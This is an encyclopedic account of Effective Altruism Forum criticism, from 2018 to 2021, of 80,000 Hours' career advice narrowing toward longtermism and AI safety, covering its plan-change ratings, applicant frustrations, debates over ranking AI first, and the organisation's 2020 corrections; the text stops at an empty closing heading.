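# Criticism of 80,000 Hours' longtermist and AI focus on the EA Forum, 2018–2021

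## What 80,000 Hours recommended and how its advice narrowed

80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of hours in a typical career, is a non-profit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning, and then to do it. Members discuss their ideas on the EA Forum, a public website where readers vote posts and comments up or down. Between 2018 and 2021, some of them used the forum to argue with 80,000 Hours staff, whose advice had moved away from global health and animal welfare and toward artificial intelligence (AI) and other work for the long-term future.

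*Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), a podcast episode recorded in November 2019, describes how the organisation began with a talk. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder and chief executive, was a student at Oxford when he heard the philosopher Toby Ord argue that some charities do far more good than others. About a week later he signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of his income. In early 2011 he and the philosopher William MacAskill gave a talk that applied the same thinking to choosing a career. About twenty people came, and about six of them later made fairly big changes to their careers. Todd and MacAskill ran the project with volunteers for a year, at first under the name High Impact Careers, and then raised enough money to hire full-time staff.

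Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who may ever live have yet to be born. In the same episode, Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, gave the argument in three steps: the welfare of future people has some value, there may be an enormous number of them, and some present actions have predictable effects on how they fare. Todd granted that each of these claims could easily be wrong. He thought the argument still held, because so many lives may be at stake that even a modest chance of affecting them matters a great deal. His reasoning relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it.

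The key ideas page, which became the organisation's main introduction to its advice in 2019, included a worked example. It assumed that civilisation has a 5% chance of lasting ten million years, which gives 5,000 expected generations of a century each. If thousands of people working together had a 55% chance of cutting the risk of early extinction by one percentage point, they would save about 28 generations in expectation (5,000 × 0.55 × 0.01), or 280 billion lives at ten billion to a generation. Wiblin and Todd acknowledged two main objections. Some philosophers hold that we have moral reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people. Others doubt that anyone can predict the distant effects of an action well enough to improve them.

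Near-termism is the Forum's label for giving priority to people and animals alive now or soon. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd describes it as a search for common-sense ways to help that bring a very high return today. Near-termists mostly work on the health of the world's poorest people or on reducing factory farming.

### The advice before 2018

The press first knew 80,000 Hours for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate more. Todd and MacAskill had opened their first lecture with the case for it, and BBC coverage established the association. The second half of the lecture covered research, advocacy and government jobs that might do even more good, and Todd turned down an offer in finance to run the organisation. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours staff recall starting with global poverty, moving on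 to factory farming because it affected far more creatures and received a thousandth of the funding, and only then considering future generations.

In 2016 the organisation collected its advice in an online career guide, which it also published as a book, *80,000 Hours* (Todd, 2016). The guide opened with articles on job satisfaction and donating 10% of one's income, and covered the world's biggest problems in its fifth part. A central idea was career capital, meaning the skills, connections and credentials that help someone have more impact later. Todd and his colleagues stressed flexible career capital, which is useful in many lines of work. They put management consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top of a separate ranking of careers. This advice suits readers who have not yet settled on a cause.

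By the end of 2017, the staff of 80,000 Hours thought they had given the wrong impression. In *Our mistakes*, the organisation's public list of its errors, they explained that engaged readers were going into consulting or software when these were rarely the best first step toward the problems the staff now ranked highest. For those problems, narrow career capital, such as knowledge of one field, usually helped more, and people could often gain it in jobs that were already useful. Some of the fields also needed people soon, which made years of preparation less valuable. In the 2019 interview, this was still the misunderstanding most on Todd's mind. He gave the example of someone who had an opening at a leading AI policy think tank but wondered whether to spend some years at the accountancy firm PwC first.

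### Priority problems and priority paths

80,000 Hours set out its new advice in an article in August 2018. On 30 September, its Forum account presented the article in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (80000_Hours, 2018) as one of the most important pieces it would publish that year. 80,000 Hours advised readers to choose two to four global problems, identify what held back progress on each, look for careers that would remove those obstacles, and focus on the ones that suited them best. It listed five broad categories meant to offer almost every graduate an option: research, government and policy, effective non-profits, applying an unusual strength in a niche that needed it, and, if none of these worked, earning to give.

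Above these categories stood the priority paths, the types of career that the staff ranked among the most valuable for those able to enter them. They warned that entry was extremely competitive. In September 2018 80,000 Hours listed ten:

- policy and strategy for AI
- technical research on AI safety, meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe
- making grants in the top problem areas
- jobs at effective altruist organisations
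- operations management (finance, hiring, offices and the like) at organisations that work on global catastrophic risks or effective altruism
- global priorities research, which asks which problems matter most
- research and strategy on biological risks
- becoming a specialist on China
- earning to give through quantitative trading
- research on the psychology of decision-making, and its use in practice

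In its annual review of December 2018, 80,000 Hours named the five problems on which it was most focused: the development of AI, biological risks, global priorities research, the growth of effective altruism, and better decision-making in institutions. Global health and farm animals were not among them. The last three of the five are not specific dangers, and their inclusion reflects a division among longtermists that Todd described in the interview. Some believe they already know which threats could ruin the future, and work on those directly. Others think the decisive moment may come later or from an unexpected source, so they favour research into priorities, a larger community of people ready to switch problems, and institutions that would cope better with whatever happens. Todd treated these views as a spectrum and wanted some work of both kinds.

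In 2019 the key ideas page replaced the career guide as the main introduction. It was more than 20,000 words long and began with the ethical views behind the advice, including longtermism, before covering problems, careers and practical planning. The page mentioned factory farming and health in poor countries as issues it had focused on in the past, and described them as "especially promising" for readers who doubted that people could or should choose a career based on its long-term effects. By late 2019 the page listed nine priority paths, and critics and staff disagreed over how many of them were really about AI. Todd said that the paths were not strictly ranked, though AI policy was at the very top. Operations management had moved down the list because many readers had followed earlier advice to take such jobs.

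The old guide stayed online throughout. Its article on job satisfaction alone drew 189,180 views in 2018, so many newcomers still read the earlier advice first.

### How 80,000 Hours measured its success

The staff judged their work by "plan changes". They counted one when a person reported changing career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change 1, 10, 100 or 1000 by how much more impact they expected the person to have than they would have had without 80,000 Hours. In an appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described what typically earned each rating.

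| Rating | Typical case | Recorded by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, or a step with about a 10% chance of leading to a change rated 10 | 1,986 |
| 10 | A junior job at an effective altruist non-profit, graduate study aimed at AI safety, or earning to give on about $200,000 a year | 133 |
| 100 | A promising position in a priority path, such as AI strategy research, or earning to give with a realistic prospect of over $1 million a year | 20 |
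| 1000 | Similar to a 100, with roughly ten times the impact | 1 |

Habiba Islam, whose case is in the appendix, attended the first talk in 2011 and pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000. She trained as a barrister, became a consultant at PwC and kept her pledge for years. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours each encouraged her to apply for an administrative job supporting two Oxford research institutes focused on the long-term future, and she took it. The staff listed the move among that year's leading examples.

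All of the changes rated 100, and most of those rated 10, concerned global catastrophic risks (worldwide disasters) or "meta" work, which builds up the movement and its research. 80,000 Hours reported this in a one-sentence note to the figures in its 2018 review. The pattern resulted partly from the rating scheme. The description of a 100 began with entry into a priority path, and those paths lay almost entirely within the priority problems. Staff had also originally meant a 100 to match the value of a donation of $1 million to $10 million to the EA Long-Term Fund, which makes grants for the long-term future. Someone who left banking to run a malaria programme had no obvious way to score 100, however well the programme went.

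This scoring gave advisers who wanted to raise the total a reason to look for the few applicants who might make a change rated 100. One entry into a priority path counted as much as a hundred new pledges to Giving What We Can, and staff suspected the true gap was wider. Their best guess gave a change rated 100 a weight of 150 and a change rated 1 a weight of 0.7, a ratio of more than 200. On these weights, about 70% of the organisation's recorded impact came from 21 of roughly two thousand changes.

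80,000 Hours openly sorted applicants for advice and gave preference to "tier 1", roughly the top fifth by their chance of entering a priority path, their concern for social impact and how much the staff could help them. In 2018 about 3,800 people joined the waiting list and 217 received one-on-one advice. That year the staff also removed several prominent surveys from the website because they had mostly brought in reports of small changes, and considered no longer counting changes rated 1. Any effect the website had on its wider readership became harder to see in the figures.

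The ratings also proved too generous. Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later questioned some of the people who had made the top-rated changes, and several said 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller part in their decisions than the 2018 review had reported. She estimated that the organisation's effect on the changes it tracked was half what the review had reported. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its list of mistakes that five changes once rated 100 or more failed the stricter standard its staff then adopted.

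### Why the organisation narrowed its advice

Todd's case, as Wiblin and colleagues recorded it, starts from longtermism and adds that some problems receive far less money than others. He thought the choice of problem was probably the most important question in a career. He compared yearly spending: around $1 trillion on education in the United States, a couple of hundred billion on climate change, and only tens of millions on AI safety research or on the worst biological risks. If each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good, an extra person achieves far more in a tiny field than in a crowded one. A naive calculation from these figures suggests that how much an extra person achieves could differ by up to 10,000 times between fields.

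Neither man took that number literally, because work on one problem also affects others, and donors or workers who find one field well supplied may move to another. When 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations in 2018, the median respondent considered a dollar for the movement's long-term fund about 20 times as effective as a dollar for its global health fund. Individual answers varied enormously, and Todd thought the group probably already leaned toward longtermism. But he argued that even a hundredfold difference would make one year of work on the better problem worth a hundred on the other.

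Another reason was the staff's judgement, in the review, that shortages of particular skills held the chosen fields back more than shortages of money. Open Philanthropy had funded longtermist work heavily over the previous five years, and Todd said this was one reason he and his colleagues now emphasised earning to give less. He still considered it a good option for people with an unusual talent for it. Mass outreach had also become less of a priority. In global health there is an obvious thing to ask of millions of people, such as giving 1% of their income, whereas in AI safety the difficulty was "figuring out what the hell to do at all".

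The staff also believed that their old material put off the readers they most wanted. A typical tier 1 applicant had studied a quantitative subject at a leading university and already read about AI safety; for such a person the career guide was too simple, and too much about the worries of undergraduates. Some outside advisers found the organisation's promotion "salesy". The podcast, whose episodes often ran to two or three hours, grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers in 2018, and Todd took this as a sign that the core audience wanted the big ideas directly and with all their nuance. The key ideas page was accordingly meant to put the organisation's most distinctive ideas first, longtermism and existential risk among them. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

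Capacity was another reason for the narrower focus, as 80,000 Hours had the equivalent of well under one full-time person writing articles in 2018. The staff did not think they could serve both a narrow and a broad audience, and expected it to be hard to keep the two apart on one website. In the appendix, 80,000 Hours said it was fairly confident that the narrower audience would bring more impact for the coming years, but that it might return to a broader one later. The staff thought other groups should provide broader advice if the movement needed it, and suggested projects for them, beginning with one-on-one advice, headhunting and specialist articles on global health and factory farming.

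## Whether the advice should serve a few key roles or everyone who asks

In late 2018 a Forum user called lexande argued that effective altruists should be more careful about recommending 80,000 Hours as a source of general career advice. The staff replied that their organisation could take two forms. One would advise a large share of graduates on careers with social impact, including how to get a job and find out what they were good at, whether or not they suited the problems and roles that the staff ranked highest. The other would identify the scarcest skills needed for the world's most pressing problems and look for people to supply them, which probably meant working with far fewer people. The staff had chosen the second. Lexande thought the choice entirely reasonable, but many people in the movement did not know about it and still sent everyone to the website.

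### Lexande's four complaints

Lexande wanted to know what it takes to get various jobs. People often follow relatives into a career, or stay in academia too long, because those are the only paths whose entry requirements they can see. 80,000 Hours gave each career a rating from 1 to 5 for how hard it was to enter, but lexande could find no explanation of what the ratings meant. The staff replied that the number only summarised a longer discussion in each career review, which was about four pages long for academia. They admitted that their shorter reviews covered entry difficulty much less well.

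The site also had almost nothing concrete on backup plans, which lexande thought most readers would need because the recommended careers were so competitive. The staff pointed to their online planning tool, where users write a Plan B, a less competitive option to switch to, and a Plan Z for when a lot goes wrong. Its examples of a Plan Z were moving back in with parents and working at last summer's deli, sleeping on a friend's sofa while spending savings, and private tutoring. Lexande replied that many people lack the parents or the savings, and that the deli might not hire them. The staff agreed that concrete suggestions were better, but doubted that effective altruists most needed help getting a job at a deli. They did not address lexande's reason for asking, which was that people without a tolerable fallback cannot safely take the risks the site encouraged.

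The staff conceded most on complaints about outdated pages. The career guide still recommended flexible career capital, partly on the grounds that readers would probably be most productive in their forties. The staff had since come to prefer narrow career capital, but they had explained this in the 2017 annual review, where few newcomers would look. They apologised and put a note at the top of the old article. In the appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours listed its failure to update its writing on career capital among the year's mistakes. Lexande had also found that the career quiz recommended the British civil service whatever the user answered, without asking whether the user was British. The staff said this happened only to people who ruled out the most competitive fields, but agreed that the quiz, which they had last reviewed in 2016, no longer reflected their views, and took down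 most links to it.

Lexande said the 80,000 Hours site had left many friends feeling demoralised and hopeless. Another commenter estimated that the advice suited the "top half of Oxford", and said it implied that a programmer who earned $200,000 and donated $60,000 was a failure. Lexande, who had studied maths at Cambridge with middling results, thought the real bar was even higher, because friends from the course had struggled to find skilled work.

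The staff said they deeply regretted having this effect, though they often heard the opposite reaction too. They said they would count the programmer as a significant success, and that many government and operations jobs did not require an elite degree. When asked, Todd said the programmer would score about 10 as a plan change, among the top 150 ever recorded, if the money went to the EA Long-Term Fund or something equivalent. Another user calculated from the staff's survey of leaders that the same donation to global health would probably score 1. The reassurance therefore applied much less to a donor who did not share the staff's view of which causes matter most.

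### The case for concentrating on a few roles

80,000 Hours staff thought progress on AI safety or biological risks depended on a small number of people with particular expertise in key positions, so one good placement could outweigh many modest improvements elsewhere.

Someone could accept this and still object to the short list of careers the staff drew from it. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), a collection of interviews with people whose work the staff admired, one contributor complained that the organisation seemed to recognise about ten legitimate careers when there were dozens. The contributor would have started from a project, such as getting AI built safely and deployed well, and asked what it needed. Such a project needs researchers, but also managers, good communicators, and people who know government, industry or information security. A path that suits only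 three people will never justify the work of researching and publishing a review, though it may be the best option for them.

A commenter on lexande's post thought the narrow approach might even put off some of the people it was meant to find, because someone capable of winning "the career lottery" could reasonably turn away from advisers who took little interest in what happened to the losers.

The staff also said that a few large career changes were easier to bring about and track than many small ones. This helps an organisation learn whether it is succeeding, but it is weak evidence about which kind of change does more good in total. The staff had tried some broader work, but their reviews of allied health, web design and executive search had taken a long time to write, attracted little attention and, as far as they knew, changed nobody's plans. A commenter called Jamie replied that this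 reflected what the existing audience wanted, and that a broader service would attract different people. Still, the reviews suggest that adding a few more pages to the same website would have achieved little.

Another argument for serving a few key roles was that nobody else did so, while general careers advice was plentiful. Lexande thought good general advice was scarce too. Most of what existed was out of date, drew its lessons from people who happened to succeed, or came from writers with no stake in the reader's success. An altruistic adviser would have better incentives, especially with someone who had pledged to donate a share of their income, because helping that person earn more would also help the causes the adviser cared about. Useful advice might also attract people who at first wanted only careers help but stayed because of the altruism.

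The staff agreed that existing advice was usually bad and said this was one reason they had founded 80,000 Hours. But they thought people lost far more impact by choosing the wrong problem than by misjudging what a job required, and that almost nobody else would develop and write up the movement's ideas about which problems to work on. Neither side had data on which mistake reduced typical readers' impact more.

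According to one commenter, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups, officially advised group leaders to emphasise 80,000 Hours heavily. Students therefore met the advice early, before anything had filtered out the majority with little chance of entering a priority path. Lexande had written the post after reading articles arguing that groups should send new members to the site. The commenter granted that this might still maximise impact, since the good done by one more person in a key role could outweigh the harm of disappointing many others. But the commenter argued that a movement that chooses to be a community also has some responsibility to look after its members.

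Someone asked whether 80,000 Hours could start a sister organisation for the wider audience. The staff had considered and rejected the idea because it would need one of their key managers, their donors would probably be less keen, and readers would find it hard to know which organisation to use. They thought a new team might do it better.

### Too many applicants for advice and for jobs

Even with its narrower focus, 80,000 Hours could not advise everyone it wanted to. In 2018 the staff advised 217 people, while about 3,800 joined the waiting list. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 10% of those on the list were tier 1 applicants. If that share held for everyone who signed up, there were nearly 400 tier 1 applicants, more than the staff could have advised even if they had turned everyone else away. More than 1,000 people were still waiting on 1 December.

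A user commenting on the Forum's page for *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* pointed out that one adviser could see about 100 people a year and asked why the organisation planned to have only four advisers. According to the review, a year of advising took about 2.3 years of staff time, including the work of attracting readers, running operations and managing the team. Hiring five people in 2019 would take up about a fifth of each team leader's time. A service for everyone on the list would have needed a much larger organisation.

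Jobs were scarce as well. Early in 2019 a former medical student from Germany, writing as "EA applicant", published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which described 20 applications that had produced no offers. The applicant had abandoned three of them, and in one case the employer decided not to hire anybody. All 20 were for longtermist work, movement-building or related activities such as grantmaking. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for one Oxford research programme and 32 for a post in MacAskill's office, and the applicant was paid for only four of the 20.

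EA applicant explained in a comment that they had applied so often partly because they believed these organisations were desperate for talented people. In the post, they summed up how the movement's message felt after so many rejections: "we meant capable people. Not you." Their disappointment was therefore connected to that message as well as to the movement's hiring.

One other applicant spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and won a place on the Oxford programme that had rejected EA applicant, but said this was possible only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents they could live with. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and work tests, was paid roughly $1,500 for them, joined CEA and found none of the processes especially aggravating. Someone else observed that scientists with doctorates also spend months looking for work, and that some apply for more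 than 50 professorships.

These stories show that able and committed people were coming away hurt, and they make it plausible that talk of a talent shortage had misled some of them. They can't be used to estimate how common this was, because people with a painful story have more reason to post, while those who quietly lose interest in the movement may never post. The staff told lexande's commenters that nobody had enough evidence to speak of "a huge fraction" of readers, since many others reported feeling more motivated. In its review, 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that people put off by its content were hard to find. It expected that there were some, but would have been surprised if they offset much of the good it did.

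The evidence had improved little by July 2024, when *Thank You For Your Time* reviewed Forum posts by job seekers and found mostly anecdotes. Such accounts can also go out of date quickly. In *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), an applicant for AI safety work described a series of rejections, then added an update reporting about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

In April 2019 Arden Koehler, who was writing for 80,000 Hours under contract and would join its staff that September, gave a personal view of the problem in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations*. Koehler (2019) argued that most people's best options lay outside explicitly effective altruist organisations. These organisations were over-represented because the staff knew them best and rarely missed their vacancies, but never heard about many excellent jobs elsewhere. The phrase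 "talent gap" had also misled people, because it referred to a lack of specific skills, and a very able person might have none of them.

Koehler thought readers were also wrong to imagine a single list of careers, ranked by impact, on which their position measured their worth. Such a ranking may not exist even in theory, because the value of one person's work often depends on what others do, and most of its entries would be closed to any given reader anyway. In Koehler's view, people should instead work out the best options on their own list, and they have no reason to feel bad about a path that was never on it. This is a good argument against shame, but it gives less practical help to readers who don't know what is on their list. Koehler admitted that this is hard to work out, and it was exactly what lexande had asked for.

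### What 80,000 Hours decided not to provide

In April 2020, Todd (2020) said in *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)* that the staff would devote at least half of their effort to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter a priority path, with "say a 5%+ chance of success". About 30% would go to other ways of working on the priority problems, or on problems that might become priorities, and 20% to a wider range of roles and causes.

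The 5% test mattered most for one-on-one advice, which took three to four hours of staff time per person. Almost all of this advice would go to people who passed the test for a priority path or something close to it. The staff expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year and could speak to only about a fifth of applicants. Todd thought more people could pass than critics assumed, because AI policy included junior government jobs and about half the staff of effective altruist organisations had not attended one of the world's top 20 universities. But someone who only just passes the test still has a 95% chance of failing in the path, so anyone near the threshold needs the kind of backup plan that lexande had asked for.

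The largest gaps were in global health and factory farming. Neither had a priority path, and the staff planned no new detailed articles on either. The staff expected about a fifth of podcast episodes to cover a wider range of problems, and the job board listed 110 jobs in global health and 50 in factory farming at the time. People over 35 or under 20 would also get less help, as would those who wanted advice in another language, or who wanted to donate or campaign without changing careers. Todd thought one-on-one advice and headhunting were the most serious shortages. Linking to other people's articles would not give readers more time with an adviser.

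The post drew an argument over whether 80,000 Hours should be impartial between causes, but it answered the question lexande had pressed in 2018 about who the advice was for. In its list of mistakes, 80,000 Hours accepted that it should have been more proactive in telling people which services it did not intend to provide.

One contributor to 80,000 Hours' anonymous interviews would have accepted an organisation that recruited only an elite and had almost no public presence, but thought a public website should not leave so many readers believing they had nothing to offer. This contributor wanted the movement to value people who kept ordinary jobs, such as flight attendant or police officer, and contributed money and ideas in their spare time. Another asked for more guidance for people who were not longtermists, to stop the movement from shrinking. A third wanted a narrower focus, with ten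 full-time staff each organising ten of the most influential American campuses.

### Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good

By April 2020 others had begun to fill the gaps. Todd mentioned two recent launches, an advising programme mainly for undergraduates and Animal Advocacy Careers, which tries to anticipate which staff animal charities will need and to match skilled people to those roles. *AMA*, a Forum thread for putting questions to careers advisers, lists a free career guide, an online course and workshops among the organisation's services. Like 80,000 Hours, it looks for the scarcest skills, but in a cause that 80,000 Hours had largely left to others.

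Probably Good is closer to the broad service that lexande wanted. It aims to help people build careers that are good for them and for the world, and offers guides, a job board and one-on-one advice. The EA Forum's reference entry *Career advising* names both organisations alongside 80,000 Hours. Probably Good's work overlaps somewhat with that of 80,000 Hours. For example, the entry lists a post in which Probably Good offers advice on biosecurity, one of 80,000 Hours' priorities.

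Some years after Todd's post, a doctor called Nick asked on the Forum whether 80,000 Hours should itself give 20–30% of its content to near-termist causes. He mostly favoured such causes, but assumed for argument's sake that longtermist work was far more important. He suggested that broader content might still eventually produce more longtermists, because more people would arrive through global health or animal welfare and some would later change their minds. He thought highly of Probably Good, but guessed that 80,000 Hours had 100 to 1,000 times its traffic. He also raised an objection to his own proposal, that promoting one set of causes to recruit for another would be somewhat disingenuous.

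The staff replied that they had no plans to focus on near-termist content. They had recently put an updated career guide for a broad audience back at the centre of the site, and the podcast and job board still covered other causes. With limited capacity, they thought extra effort would do more good making the site less off-putting to mid-career people. One of the advisers was glad that Probably Good was trying a different approach, and said the organisation was younger and growing quickly.

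One reply gave Nick's theory some support. A researcher on global catastrophic risks had found 80,000 Hours in 2019 as a medical student interested in global health, and had moved into biosecurity after taking its advice. The researcher was glad of the change, but estimated a 20–40% chance that they would never have applied if it had been clear then how longtermist the organisation was.

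## Whether AI safety deserved first place

Advising a few people for a few roles makes sense only if the adviser has picked the right roles. 80,000 Hours picked them using its ranking of the world's problems, which has put AI first since 2016. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a summary of that year's ranking, reports that on the staff's baseline assumptions, work on AI risk, at the top, was more than a thousand times as promising as work on health in the developing world, at the bottom. Readers who disagreed could change the assumptions in a quiz.

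80,000 Hours staff later dropped their numerical estimates. In a Forum thread, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, they explained that the estimates had not really driven their views and gave a misleading sense of precision. The ranking therefore rests on judgement. It starts from Wiblin's case for longtermism, that future people matter and that present actions can improve their prospects. The staff add that advanced AI is among the largest threats to those prospects and that few people work on reducing that threat. They conclude that someone well suited to this work should seriously consider it, taking into account how other people are already spread across problems.

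In its current explanation of the ranking, 80,000 Hours says that people may do 100 times as much good in a job that fits them better, which can make a lower-ranked problem the right choice. It also advises large groups to spread out, because each extra person adds less to a crowded field. So someone can agree that AI comes first and still have good reason to work on malaria.

### EarlyVelcro's objections

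In November 2019 the Forum user EarlyVelcro complained that the key ideas page had "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". EarlyVelcro thought the field was respectable and worth funding, but doubted that leading organisations should put it above every other cause.

Part of the doubt was about timing. EarlyVelcro was unsure whether advanced AI would arrive within the next several decades, and argued that if it was far off, people working on it now would have much less influence. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, looked to EarlyVelcro like a set of brittle tricks that generalised badly. A commenter replied that deep learning had become useful enough to attract far more money and talent than ever before, so even several further breakthroughs might come fairly quickly.

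EarlyVelcro also believed that most researchers had come to expect a gradual takeoff, in which the effects of AI build up slowly across many systems, and found it harder to see how safety work would help in that case. Another commenter doubted that anyone knew what most researchers expected, and suggested that those who feared a sudden leap might keep quiet to avoid looking like extremists, putting talented people off the field, or seeming to spread fear to get funding. The commenter admitted that these were "wild speculations", and someone else guessed the opposite, that people tend to exaggerate risks. Without a proper survey of researchers, neither guess is strong evidence of what most of them expected.

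One argument against giving AI safety first place was that leading safety researchers now expected AI to be safe by default, without further help from effective altruists. Rohin Shah, one of those researchers, replied in the comments. He was then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and had put the chance of safety at 90% in an interview with AI Impacts, a research group. As Bergal reported in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up. He told EarlyVelcro that a 90% chance of safety still leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is worth reducing. AI Impacts had also sought out people with optimistic views, so its interviews could not show what the field as a whole believed.

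Shah did not want anyone to take the number too seriously, and said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95%. The estimate covered only cases where an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what humans want. It left out, for example, a future in which AI serves some groups and disregards the values of others. He also gave about a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive within two decades through one particular kind of training. His optimism about safety therefore did not support EarlyVelcro's doubts about timing.

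A 10% risk is large enough for the argument because the worked example on the key ideas page needed a cut of only one percentage point. But whether AI ranks first also depends on how much of that risk another worker could remove. In a separate Forum discussion, a commenter observed that people who accepted an uncertain 10% estimate might conclude that biosecurity or global governance mattered more.

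EarlyVelcro thought nobody knew how much another AI safety worker could achieve. It was unclear which safety research was useful, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-known groups, had stopped sharing much of its work. A commenter defended the institute's secrecy as reasonable given its past record and noted that other groups were more open, but this didn't address the wider doubt. 80,000 Hours now gives a better reply in explaining its ranking. Its staff are relatively open to problems where it is very uncertain what to do, or even whether the work has much effect, because they care about expected value. They list this among their most controversial assumptions, and a reader who wants more confidence of making a difference has reason to reject it.

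EarlyVelcro estimated that over 99.9% of the population could not do productive safety research. A commenter suggested that some of them might still learn one area well enough to mentor others. The estimate is a strong argument against sending every newcomer to the page, but it doesn't undermine the ranking, since a problem can be the most pressing in the world even if few people can work on it.

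EarlyVelcro's remaining objection was that work on poverty or animal welfare may also affect distant generations, by spreading better values or through other knock-on effects. This was more awkward for longtermists because it accepted their concern for the future. On the key ideas page, the staff had recommended these causes mainly to readers who did not want to focus on long-term effects, as if the causes had no such effects worth counting. Neither Todd nor his colleague Howie Lempel addressed this in the thread. EarlyVelcro did not estimate the size of these effects, and without an estimate there is no way to tell whether they would change the ranking of causes.

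Another commenter in the thread traced the focus on AI to population ethics, the branch of philosophy behind one of the objections Wiblin and Todd had acknowledged. The page's example counted people as "saved" if they were born, so a reader who sees no moral reason to create more happy people would not count most of the example's 280 billion lives, however dangerous AI turned out to be.

### What readers thought the staff believed

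Todd's main reply was that EarlyVelcro had misrepresented the page. He said that only two of its nine priority paths were directly about AI safety, and that the staff had also discussed other problems, personal fit and the need for people to coordinate. A commenter found this count "slightly disingenuous", though not deliberately so, because many of the other paths could help AI safety indirectly. For instance, someone who makes grants in the top problem areas may spend much of the money on AI.

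Lempel agreed that the page could give the wrong impression. Most of the other paths and problems on it were about building capacity or working out priorities, and the staff had not named the less-explored problems they also hoped people would look into. He said the organisation's output had focused particularly heavily on AI over the previous year, and he expected AI's share to fall. Like Todd, he denied that the staff wanted the whole movement to work on AI. Neither rejected the ranking. The page rated biological risks below AI because the staff thought they were less likely to threaten humanity's whole future and that AI was more likely to shape that future in other ways.

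Early in 2020 Brenton Mayer, another member of staff, checked how large the misunderstanding was. He asked several highly engaged members of the movement how they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI relative to other longtermist priorities, then asked his colleagues for their own views. According to 80,000 Hours' list of its mistakes, the members overestimated the relative value that staff placed on AI careers by a factor of two to five, and the share of the movement's labour that staff wanted to go to AI by a factor of about two.

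This was an informal poll of an unstated number of people, and 80,000 Hours published neither the questions nor the individual answers. It is decent evidence that the staff had a communication problem, since even people who followed the organisation closely had misread it. It can't show what newcomers believed, and they might have been further off or had no view at all. More importantly, Mayer asked only about AI and other longtermist priorities, so the staff could have corrected every one of these impressions without ranking global health any higher.

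### The corrections of 2020

The staff chose moderate remedies. They considered a blunt post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, but feared people would overcorrect, as readers had after an earlier post about earning to give. They did not want to drive people away from the problem they still ranked first.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours aired criticism of the case for AI safety on its own podcast. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers they had attracted. Apart from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, there was very little writing on how an AI accident could destroy humanity's future. Garfinkel thought that the arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on toy thought experiments. They often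 assumed that one system would make a massive jump in ability, which he saw no clear reason to expect. They also assumed that human preferences were too subtle to specify, although machine learning already produced behaviour that nobody could write down precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters.

Garfinkel criticized the reasons people gave for counting AI among the largest threats, but he still believed that working on it was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. He knew of no certain way to do that, so he thought a neglected field with some plausible routes to success compared well with most others. His criticism was not a response to Mayer's poll. Garfinkel said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he and Lempel had recorded the interview about a year before its release in July 2020, and Todd had mentioned the recording in his reply to EarlyVelcro.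 The staff acknowledge that they were considering several of their remedies before the poll.

80,000 Hours' other main remedy was to publish two lists on the Forum in 2020, covering problems and careers beyond its existing priorities. In the list of problems, it reported that many of its advisers wanted 5–20% of the movement's resources to go to issues the movement had not worked on much, and thought the current share was well below that. The staff drew on suggestions from six advisers and sorted the problems into three groups.

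| Group | Issues | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Might match the top priorities | 17 | Great power conflict, governance of outer space, voting reform |
| Other longtermist issues | 8 | Economic growth, migration restrictions, wild animal welfare |
| Other global issues | 5 | Mental health, access to pain relief, smoking in poorer countries |

Twenty-five of the thirty issues therefore came from a search for ways to improve the long-term future. 80,000 Hours thought work on the last five might do as much good as extra work on factory farming or global health. This strengthened the case for working on pain relief but did not change the ranking of global health. One of the twenty-five, "broadly promoting positive values", came closer to EarlyVelcro's point about knock-on effects. The staff noted that some people defended farm animal welfare as a way to spread such values, and compared it with AI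 safety research, while others disagreed.

For its list of careers, 80,000 Hours looked specifically for paths that might shape the long-term future, including historian of long-run trends, specialist on Russia or India, and journalist. Some of the paths still involved AI, such as expertise in AI hardware and non-technical jobs at leading AI companies. These lists were a reasonable answer to readers who thought longtermism meant only AI, but they offered very little to those who objected to longtermism or thought health and animals deserved equal attention.

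By July 2022 the staff believed the correction had gone far enough, and perhaps too far. In a note added to its list of mistakes, 80,000 Hours said its recent content had probably understated how highly it ranked AI. Todd later wrote that the organisation had been too slow to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT came out that November.

### The shift toward AGI in 2025

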